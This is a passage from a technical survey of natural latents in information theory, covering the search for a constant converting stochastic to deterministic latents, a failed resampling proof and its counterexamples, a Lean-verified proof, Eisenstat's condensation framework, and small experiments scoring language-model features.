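Two long batches of flips of the same coin show the difficulty. A batch with 500 heads supports nearly the same predictions as one with 501, while batches with 300 and 700 heads support very different ones, and the predictions change gradually in between. A deterministic latent has to divide this range of counts into bands, so we have to choose how wide to make them, just as Alice and Bob had to when they rounded their counts.

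Under a normal approximation, the best spacing between bands is about five times the sampling error of one batch, or about eight percentage points for 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin. Let Γ be the band that contains Alice's proportion of heads. Bob has about 0.74 bits of uncertainty about Γ, and Γ leaves about 0.51 bits of dependence between the batches unexplained. The total of 1.25 bits does not change as the batches get longer. The best noisy latent totals 0.62 bits, half as much. If no other function of the batches does better than these bands, C is at least about 2.

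A general proof has to find good cuts in every distribution, including those whose values don't lie on a scale, and the added error can't grow with the number of values. The exact theorem, like the intersection rule, might have no approximate version. *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (2012) describes other statements about entropy that hold when certain errors are exactly zero but can fail badly when the errors are tiny. For example, if a is independent of b, both unconditionally and given c, then I(c;d) ≤ I(c;d|a) + I(c;d|b) for any d. If the two independences fail by a negligible amount, the left side can be far larger than the right.

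### The price for the noisy copy

The noisy copy gives a lower bound on C. The table gives errors in bits, with deterministic redundancy errors for the first three latents and stochastic redundancy errors for the last three.

| Latent | Redundancy errors | Mediation error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0 and 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| X1 itself | 0 and 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Whether both coins show heads | 0.234 and 0.234 | 0.007 | 0.476 |
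| Wyner's hidden bit | 0.171 and 0.171 | 0 | 0.342 |
| Bit that matches both coins 85% of the time | 0.090 and 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.271 |
| Bit that matches both coins 86% of the time | 0.102 and 0.102 | 0.065 | 0.269 |

There are only a few functions of two coins, and X1 has the lowest total. Comparing it with Wyner's bit shows that C is at least 0.469/0.342, or 1.37. Using the last bit in the table instead raises this lower bound to 1.74. That bit equals the coins' common face 96% of the time when they match and is equally likely to be heads or tails when they don't.

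Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, studied this kind of latent for all pairs of fair coins. The worst ratio they found was 1.818, which occurs when the coins disagree about 11% of the time. At that point, X1 and a constant both have totals of half a bit. They showed that small changes can't improve the noisy latent and believed, but did not prove, that no other change could either. Yu's theorem on the Gray–Wyner network completes the proof, because S(Λ) depends on the latent only through the quantities the theorem describes. A long computer search over variables with three values found no ratio above 1.79 that held up.

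The ratio changes to 2.6 if one compares the largest of the three errors instead of their sum. The best function of the coins is then "whether both coins show heads", with a largest error of 0.234 bits, while the noisy latent with three equal errors has a largest error of 0.090 bits. A reader found almost exactly this case in 2025, with two coins that disagree 10.08% of the time.

### Resampling

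In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof and said that a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. If all three stochastic errors are at most ε, the proof was supposed to yield a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9ε. They expected to drop stochastic latents almost entirely, starting with a rewrite of their paper on translation around deterministic ones. That paper came out in September. Its theorems don't depend on the August proof, but the proof was part of the reason for its choice of definition.

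The proof begins by resampling. Alice throws away the value of Λ and draws a new one, Λ′, from the distribution p(λ|x2), looking only at X2. The error I(Λ′;X1|X2) is then exactly zero. If X1 and X2 contain nearly the same information about Λ, the new draw should behave much like the old value, so the other redundancy error should stay small too. A separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued for this in three steps:

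1. Replace Λ with a latent that equals Λ with a small probability and is otherwise blank. Every error shrinks by the same factor, so if the claim fails anywhere, it also fails for arbitrarily small errors. It is enough to prove it there.
2. When two distributions are very close, their KL divergence is approximately proportional to the squared distance between the lists of square roots of their probabilities. That distance, the Hellinger distance, obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not.
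3. Three hops of length √ε lead from one side of the desired comparison to the other. The whole trip is at most 3√ε long, and squaring it gives 9ε.

Gillen and Harwood had planned to work on the bounty but took up the proof as practice instead. After about 20 hours they found that the second step fails. The approximation requires the ratio of each event's two probabilities to be close to 1, and step 1 makes both probabilities small without changing their ratio. If one distribution makes an event a million times as likely as the other does, the event's contribution to the KL divergence is 6.4 times what the approximation gives, however rare the event is.

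They also had counterexamples to the claim itself, in which one outcome had nearly all the probability. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and had blamed rounding errors. Gillen spent a day looking for such an error before the two of them turned to arbitrary-precision software.

A smoke alarm is a simpler case of the same kind. Suppose there is a fire one day in a million, the alarm almost always sounds when there is a fire, and there is a false alarm one day in ten million. X1 is whether there is a fire, X2 is whether the alarm sounds, and Λ is X1. When the alarm sounds, the odds are ten to one in favor of a fire. This remaining uncertainty accounts for nearly all of the latent's error, and it averages 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ bits over all days.

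Redrawing the latent from the alarm alone gives Λ′, which equals "fire" ten times out of eleven after a false alarm. Someone who knows that there is no fire, but has not heard the alarm, would give this a probability of about one in ten million. The alarm therefore adds about 23 bits of information each time this happens, and the new latent has an error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ bits, which is 4.6 times the original. If fires and false alarms are both a billion times rarer, the factor is 10.2, which exceeds the supposed limit of 9, and it grows without bound as they get rarer still. This example does not refute the conjecture, because X1 is already a good deterministic latent.

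The August proof then merged values of the resampled latent. It started with a latent that no other latent beats on all three errors. The step relied on the claim that any two of its values that can occur with the same value of X2 must give identical predictions, so merging them would increase none of the errors and would leave a function of X2. The noisy copy is a counterexample to this step too. Let Λ′ copy X2 with an error rate of 10%. Its errors are 0, 0.211 and 0.211 bits, so by this argument some function of X2 should be no worse on any of them. But the only functions of X2 are a constant, with an error of 0.531 bits, and X2 itself, with an error of 0.469 bits.

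The proof's mistake is in how it weights the errors. It assumes the unbeatable latent minimizes a weighted sum of the three errors, and it needs some weight on the nonzero errors. But when one error is exactly zero, a latent may be unbeatable only because that error has all the weight.

### Attempts at repair

Soon after the counterexamples appeared, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw at over 80%. Gillen expected the theorem to be rescued. In a week of searching, he had not found a pair where the best deterministic latent was more than twice as bad as the best stochastic one. He was right about the theorem, but the attempts to repair the resampling argument did not prove it.

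One of these repairs is a correct inequality. If we impose the two redundancy conditions in turn on the original distribution, the KL divergence of the original from the result is at most the sum of the two original errors. In the alarm example, this divergence is small, so someone who assumed the resampled latent would still predict the real one well. But the August proof needed the error of the resampled latent under its own probabilities, and under those the one-in-ten-million surprise does happen.

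On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling claim for a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

This quantity never exceeds 1 bit, so an extremely improbable event can't make it arbitrarily large. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality. The original errors are ε₁ and ε₂ for the two redundancy conditions and ε₃ for mediation. Resampling from X1 makes the first error zero, and the other two become at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)², so neither is more than five times the original total.

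The proof is short, readable and correct, but it doesn't prove the conjecture, because the latent it produces has one error of zero but can still be noisy. Jensen–Shannon errors also don't bound the entropies in the theorem about Alice and Bob, since an event can be rare enough to barely affect the errors and still carry many bits. Lorell was unsure whether the theory should adopt the new measure.

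By January 2026 Gillen and Harwood had nearly finished a proof for two fair coins, but they had no good lead on the general case. Their most natural idea was to use only three latents: X1, X2 and a constant. At least one of these always has a total no larger than the minimum of H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) and I(X1;X2). If every noisy latent had a total of at least a fixed fraction of that minimum, the conjecture would follow.

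A commenter gave a counterexample to this. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but X1, X2 and a constant each have an error of k bits. So a proof has to build Γ from the structure of the pair. Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in a year or two.

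### 1771

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month working with language models to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof, announced on 11 August 2026, establishes the full conjecture with C = 1771. Lorell didn't write it out in prose.

The proof is correct, and there is good reason to think that it proves the right statement. Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its author meant, but someone else had already translated the conjecture into Lean without using AI, and a short connecting argument derived that version from Lorell's. Another commenter had spent weeks having Anthropic's model Claude Fable attempt the same theorem. They gave up because the model kept finding and patching flaws in its work, which made it impossible to know how much of the argument was sound.

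The constant fell quickly, first to 698 with Fable's help and then to 96 in a later proof. A contributor also raised the lower bound to 1.948 from 1.838, the value that had kept appearing in Lorell's experiments. Lorell hopes for a value between 2 and 5.

Whether C is 2 or 96 matters in practice. Every pair has a constant latent whose total error is the pair's mutual information, so the theorem is informative only when C · S(Λ) is smaller than that. With C = 96, the bound for the noisy copy is 96 × 0.269, or 25.8 bits, while the constant latent's error is 0.531 bits. For two batches of coin flips, the bound is 96 × 0.62, or about 60 bits, and the batches' mutual information doesn't reach that until each contains about 5 × 10³⁶ flips. The bands of eight percentage points have a far smaller error than the theorem guarantees. At present the theorem shows that the noise can be removed in principle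 for pairs whose errors are tiny compared with their mutual information, but it gives no useful bound for the examples that motivated it.

The same contributor, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extended the result to any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number. After completing the Lean proof, the contributor noticed that it covered only weak redundancy, where the latent must be recoverable from the observables when any one is left out. A further proof covered strong redundancy and every case in between.

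### Why the theorem adds up the errors

Some readers wanted a cleaner statement, in which some Γ has a mediation error no larger than Λ's and redundancy errors at most a constant times Λ's. In the online discussion, Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's models, gave a counterexample that uses the noisy copy.

Suppose Λ reveals X1 with probability 0.01 and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.0047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly more than Λ's. Every other function of the two coins has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times Λ's total. Lowering the probability that Λ reveals X1 makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

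The counterexample works because a noisy latent can mix X1 with a constant in any proportion, while functions of the coins give only a few combinations of errors. It also depends on requiring that Γ have no more mediation error than Λ. If Γ may have 10% more, the constant qualifies whenever Λ reveals X1 less than about 9% of the time, and the ratio for this family never exceeds 11. A version with some such allowance may be true. Lorell's theorem avoids the problem by adding up the errors, so a slightly larger mediation error raises the total only slightly.

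### What an unread proof leaves out

The theorem gives no way to find Γ for a given pair other than trying every function. In the exact case the graph determines where the cuts go, but the proof doesn't identify a feature of the pair that does so here. It is also unclear why the problem was so hard. One reader asked Lorell whether a missing theory would make the proof short or whether the conjecture was just unnatural. Lorell had no idea, and hadn't yet studied the details of the proof carefully.

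The proof with C = 698 gives some hints. It uses the maximal correlation between X1 and X2, which Witsenhausen used in 1975 to test for a common part, and Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products. Both tools are classical, but nobody has explained how they combine. Lorell expects a nearly tight constant to be more instructive, since a proof that is loose by a factor of 50 can work without using the mechanism that governs the problem. That seems right, and it is a reason to care about the constant even if you never plug numbers into it. The contributor who extended the theorem doubts that the constant matters much for Wentworth and Lorell's wider program compared with other open questions.

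### Long lists remove the noise for free

Information theorists had a constant of 1 in two special cases. In the first, two of the latent's errors are zero, and Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved that noise doesn't help. The second concerns long lists of independent draws and comes from a 1970s lemma by Rudolf Ahlswede and János Körner, which *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* restates.

Suppose we draw n independent copies of X1, X2 and any latent Λ. The lemma gives a function Γ of the two observed lists. For large n, knowing Γ leaves the same uncertainty per draw about the X1 list, the X2 list and the pair of lists as knowing Λ leaves about X1, X2 and the pair. Roughly, we replace the noise with a large catalog of possible lists of latent values, fixed in advance, and Γ is the first entry that fits the observed lists.

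All three errors carry over. The mediation error depends only on those uncertainties, so it is the same per draw. For redundancy, Γ is a function of the two lists, which gives

H(Γ|X1 list) = H(Γ) − I(Γ;X1 list) ≈ n [ I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1) ] = n I(Λ;X2|X1)

and likewise for X2. The deterministic errors per draw therefore equal the stochastic ones. For a single noisy copy, the best function of the coins has a total error of 0.469 bits. For a million of them, some function of the lists comes close to 0.269 bits per pair. Wentworth and Lorell's bounty had mentioned spreading costs across many systems as a possible exception to its terms, and this lemma does so without any loss.

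The lemma doesn't apply to a single pair observed once, which is Alice and Bob's situation. They watch one room or one gas, not many independent copies of the same experiment. Unlike the classical results, the Lean proof covers a single pair with three nonzero errors, so the universal constant looks new.

A related question remains open for individual strings, where Kolmogorov complexity replaces entropy. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) asks whether the information a string x shares with the pair (y, z) is at most x's two redundancy errors plus some function of a suitable common information of y and z. The question includes strings x that no short program can compute from y and z, which are the counterpart of noisy latents.

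## Later theory and use

Wentworth and Lorell ended their 2025 paper with the hope that others would build on natural latents "both theoretically and empirically". Most of this work so far has been theoretical. Sam Eisenstat's condensation, also published in 2025, similarly aims to find conditions under which two people who model the same data end up with the same concepts. But it gives every group of observables its own latent, whereas a natural latent is a single variable.

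### A latent for every subset

A single latent works well for two observables but less well for more. If the observables are several dogs and several cats, all the animals have something in common, but the dogs also share something that the cats lack, and the cats share something that the dogs lack. A variable that every animal determines can capture only what they all have in common.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of Eisenstat's paper, explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Material relevant to two questions belongs in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would have to fetch two copies for a visitor who asked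 both.

In the mathematical version, the questions are observables X1, ..., Xn, and each nonempty set A of observables has a latent Λ_A. The set A is the latent's scope, and many of the latents may be constants. The latents whose scope includes an observable must together determine it. The score of a set B of observables is

score(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | latents whose scopes strictly contain A), over all A that overlap B

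Each latent counts only for the information it adds to the more general ones, because using a specialized latent always involves using the general ones too.

The latents that overlap B determine the observables in B, so the score is never below H(X_B), the joint entropy of those observables. The chain rule splits the excess into two parts that are never negative:

- the error of a Bayes net over these latents, in which each one depends directly only on those with larger scopes
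- the uncertainty about these latents that remains after observing everything in B

The first part generalizes the mediation error, and the second generalizes the deterministic redundancy error. If the excess is zero for every B, the condensation is perfect. In that case each observable determines every latent whose scope includes it, and the Bayes net holds exactly.

### Three words

Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) has a small example in which the three observables are words. A fair coin flip determines their shared topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". One word has 2 bits of entropy, two words have 3 and all three have 4, because they share the topic. The table gives the excess score, in bits, for four ways to arrange this information.

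| Arrangement | Question about one word | About two words | About all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic shared by all three, each choice of word separate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each word stored whole, nothing shared | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything in one shared latent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only, word 1 stored whole | 0 | 1 if word 1 is included, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The third arrangement is the goal of ordinary compression. It is as short as possible, but a clerk has to read all 4 bits to answer a question about one word. The last arrangement stores the topic twice, and every question that involves both copies takes an extra bit.

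The topic is also an exact natural latent over the three words, so this example doesn't distinguish the two theories. An earlier example does, in which A, B and C are independent fair bits and the observables are (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). No natural latent exists over all three observables, but there is a perfect condensation, which assigns each bit to the two observables that contain it.

Some distributions have no perfect condensation either. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 record whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent that each of two bits determines on its own must be constant. The only latents left are the three bits themselves, whose entropies sum to 3 bits, while their joint entropy is 2 bits.

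### When two people condense the same data

Eisenstat's agreement theorem for the perfect case concerns two perfect condensations of the same observables, Alice's and Bob's. For any set A, Alice's latents whose scopes contain A together determine Bob's latents whose scopes contain A, and vice versa. Individual latents need not match, because Alice can repeat the topic inside her latent for the first word and her condensation will still be perfect.

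This follows from repeatedly applying the theorem that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Let W be all of Alice's latents whose scopes contain observables 1, 2 and 3. Bob's latents with 1 in their scopes determine observable 1, which determines W. By the same argument, his latents with 2 in their scopes also determine W. Bob's Bayes net makes these two collections independent given the latents they share. The shared latents are therefore a mediator, and W is redundant over the two collections, so the shared latents determine W. Repeating the step with observable 3 shows that Bob's latents whose scopes contain all three observables determine W.

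The approximate bound from that theorem gives, at the end of the same steps,

H(W | Bob's latents that contain A) ≤ Σ H(W|Xi) + (errors in Bob's independences)

where the sum runs over the observables in A and there is one independence error per step. With two observables, this is exactly the earlier bound. Eisenstat's general theorem has the same two kinds of term, but it also allows a wider choice of Bob's latents, since with small errors the information in one of Alice's concepts may be spread over several of his neighboring ones.

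Eisenstat's 2026 survey *Research directions in condensation* discusses when this general theorem gives useful bounds. It proposes a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which requires that there be few latents, that Bob's independences nearly hold, and that any sufficiently large group of observables within a latent's scope nearly determine that latent. If the scopes of different latents also differ by enough observables, Alice's and Bob's latents should correspond one to one. Without that separation, a small set of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's. The survey describes these results informally, without a theorem statement or proof.

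Its worked example is a collection of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice, the latents are the biases, and each die contributes to many observations. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, but some natural ones don't fit. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall position and another the shape of a branch. We may need observations near the branch to determine the tree's position, so the two latents are hard to separate unless their scales are very different.

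A random walk is another awkward case. Alice can summarize a walk by its position halfway through, then by a position inside each half, and so on. Bob can do the same with different cut points. Both summaries satisfy the independence conditions exactly, but none of Alice's positions is the same as any of Bob's. At most, we can expect a few of Bob's positions to nearly determine each of Alice's.

### Natural latents inside condensation

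Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C related condensation to natural latents in 2026. Suppose a condensation's excess is at most ε for every set B. Choose any group of observables and collect all the latents whose scopes include at least two of them. This collection is a mediator with error at most ε, and the group determines it to within ε bits even when any one member is left out. The collection is therefore a natural latent in the weak sense. In the example with bits A, B and C, the collection is all three bits, and any two observables determine it.

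The collection gives an ordinary natural latent when nearly everything in it belongs to latents whose scopes contain the whole group, as with the topic of the three words.

In the other direction, suppose Λ is a natural latent whose mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε. Give Λ the scope of all the observables, and store each observable whole in its own latent. For any set B of observables, the excess is the mediation error within B plus H(Λ|X_B), so it is at most 2ε.

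With only two observables, the excess is H(Λ|X1) for X1 and H(Λ|X2) for X2. For the pair it is I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2), and the second term is zero if Λ is a function of the observables. The three excesses are then exactly the three errors of a deterministic natural latent. No latent over the noisy copy makes all three errors small, so condensation does not solve that case either.

Gillen and Daniel C also show that the agreement theorem for two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. When Alice's and Bob's natural latents are both placed at the set of all observables, they must determine each other, because no scope is larger. This perfect version doesn't cover the case where Bob's latent is only a mediator. The inequality with errors covers this case because it uses Alice's redundancy errors and Bob's independence errors, but not Bob's redundancy.

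Condensation looks better than natural latents as an account of concepts in general, since most concepts overlap and apply to some things but not others. A reader who wanted only one agreement theorem would choose Eisenstat's. But that theorem doesn't replace the converse result for natural latents, that Alice can be sure of translation only if her latent is redundant. Natural latents also require less agreement, since Alice and Bob need to agree on just two parts of the world, whereas getting a whole system of concepts from condensation requires them to agree on every observable in the list.

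In condensation, the mathematics of natural latents appears as the two-observable case and as the step that the proof repeats. That step is the inequality that Makarychev and colleagues had published by 2002, so its reuse is little evidence that the mathematics was new. Condensation adds the arrangement by subsets and a single score that measures both kinds of error.

So far, the people building on condensation are mostly people who were already interested in natural latents. Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who found the flaws in the August 2025 proof, have both written about it. Harwood's *Condensation* (22 November 2026) slowly explains the definitions and scoring functions, with some proofs, because several people had found the condensation paper hard to read. It is at least the fifth explanatory post in about a year, and it leaves the theorems on perfect condensation for a sequel.

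### A test with three variables

Natural latents suggest a test on data that doesn't require guessing a hidden variable. The test is to find three observed variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If X3 mediates between X1 and X2, its mediation error as a latent over them is zero. If X1 mediates between X2 and X3, then I(X3;X2|X1), one of the stochastic redundancy errors of X3, is zero. If X2 mediates between X1 and X3, the other redundancy error, I(X3;X1|X2), is zero. By symmetry, each variable is a stochastic natural latent over the other two, and a statistician can estimate the errors from the data.

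Three unrelated variables pass the test trivially, so the errors matter only in comparison with the information the variables share. In each row of the table, the three errors are equal, and each pair of variables has the same mutual information. All figures are in bits.

| Three variables | Each error | Mutual information of each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits that nearly always agree (each pattern of disagreement has probability 0.001) | 0.013 | 0.962 |
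| The noisy copy and the bit that matches both coins 85% of the time | 0.090 | 0.531 |
| Three copies of a hidden fair bit, each wrong 10% of the time | 0.091 | 0.320 |
| Three Gaussian thermometer readings, each pair with correlation 0.99 | 0.205 | 2.826 |
| Three independent fair coins | 0 | 0 |

The third thermometer's reading is an ordinary observation rather than an optimized latent, but it still reaches the minimum error found earlier for a Gaussian pair with that correlation.

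A triple that passes is good evidence of a stochastic natural latent. Getting a deterministic one from it is harder, because the constant in the computer-checked theorem is still too large to give a useful guarantee, even for the bits that nearly always agree.

The test also needs a lot of data when the variables can take many values. Estimates of conditional mutual information from samples are biased upward, so even perfect mediators seem to fail slightly. With three fair bits and 1,000 samples, the bias is about 0.0014 bits. With three variables that take 100 values each, reducing the bias to 0.01 bits takes about 70 million samples. Anyone testing image patches would have to summarize them first, and a poor summary could discard the latent.

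Published runs of this test on real data are hard to find, as are applications of natural latents to any dataset or trained network. Citations of the 2025 paper are also hard to find outside the alignment researchers who discuss it online. Some of this work may exist, and the paper came out in September 2025, so there has been little time for others to cite it. The paper contains no data, and its only worked numbers are in the calculation about Carol's coin. The test with 24 measurements in an earlier post used simulated data.

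Wentworth and Lorell make a prediction that experimenters could check, though they present it as intuition, not as a theorem. A system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent the natural latent there, because it is the smallest mediator. A system whose reasoning must survive the loss of any one input should also tend to represent the natural latent, because it is the largest redundant latent. For example, the color of a bicycle is visible in almost every small patch of a photograph of it, so an image network with either limitation should represent the color.

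### Condensation scores on a language model

The closest thing to an application so far uses condensation. Kirchner computed the condensation score for features taken from language models, including GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The observables were the words in a short passage, and the candidate concepts came from the model's internal activations after it had processed the whole passage.

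Kirchner compared three ways to extract candidates. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in the activations, only a few of which are active for any one input. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each candidate into a yes/no feature whose scope was the words it correlated with, and measured how many bits the best features saved compared with storing every word separately.

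The first dataset had eight positions and seven planted yes/no concepts: one for all eight positions, one for each half and one for each neighboring pair. Each concept was present 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts would give. It scored best when its features were active 15% of the time, although nothing in the method specified that rate. PCA and the random directions did much worse.

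On 50,000 eight-word openings from children's stories, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller. The best feature from the sparse autoencoder responded to "once upon a time there was a".

The ranking changed, with PCA performing best, when the prompt was five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared concept in these prompts is the first word, which was one of 50 and so takes 5.6 bits to specify. Each sparse autoencoder feature picked out a single word, so four of them carry only about 0.56 bits. Each PCA feature was active for about a fifth of the words, so four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits. PCA's lead shrank when Kirchner reduced the pool to eight words.

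None of the methods found much shared information in random 12-word windows of web text, where every score was within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. Because each window starts at an arbitrary point, its third or seventh position has no particular role. Kirchner suggests phrases or clauses as better observables. How the text is divided into parts matters here as much as the choice of parts does for Alice and Bob.

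These results show that the score can rank methods sensibly, and that it depends on whether the features have the same form as the shared concept. Kirchner warns that the size of the differences depends on arbitrary choices, although the order of the methods stayed the same. The experiment doesn't test the agreement theorem. Kirchner proposes testing it by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find. Both autoencoders would describe the same network, so testing translation between Alice and Bob would also require two networks trained separately on the same data.
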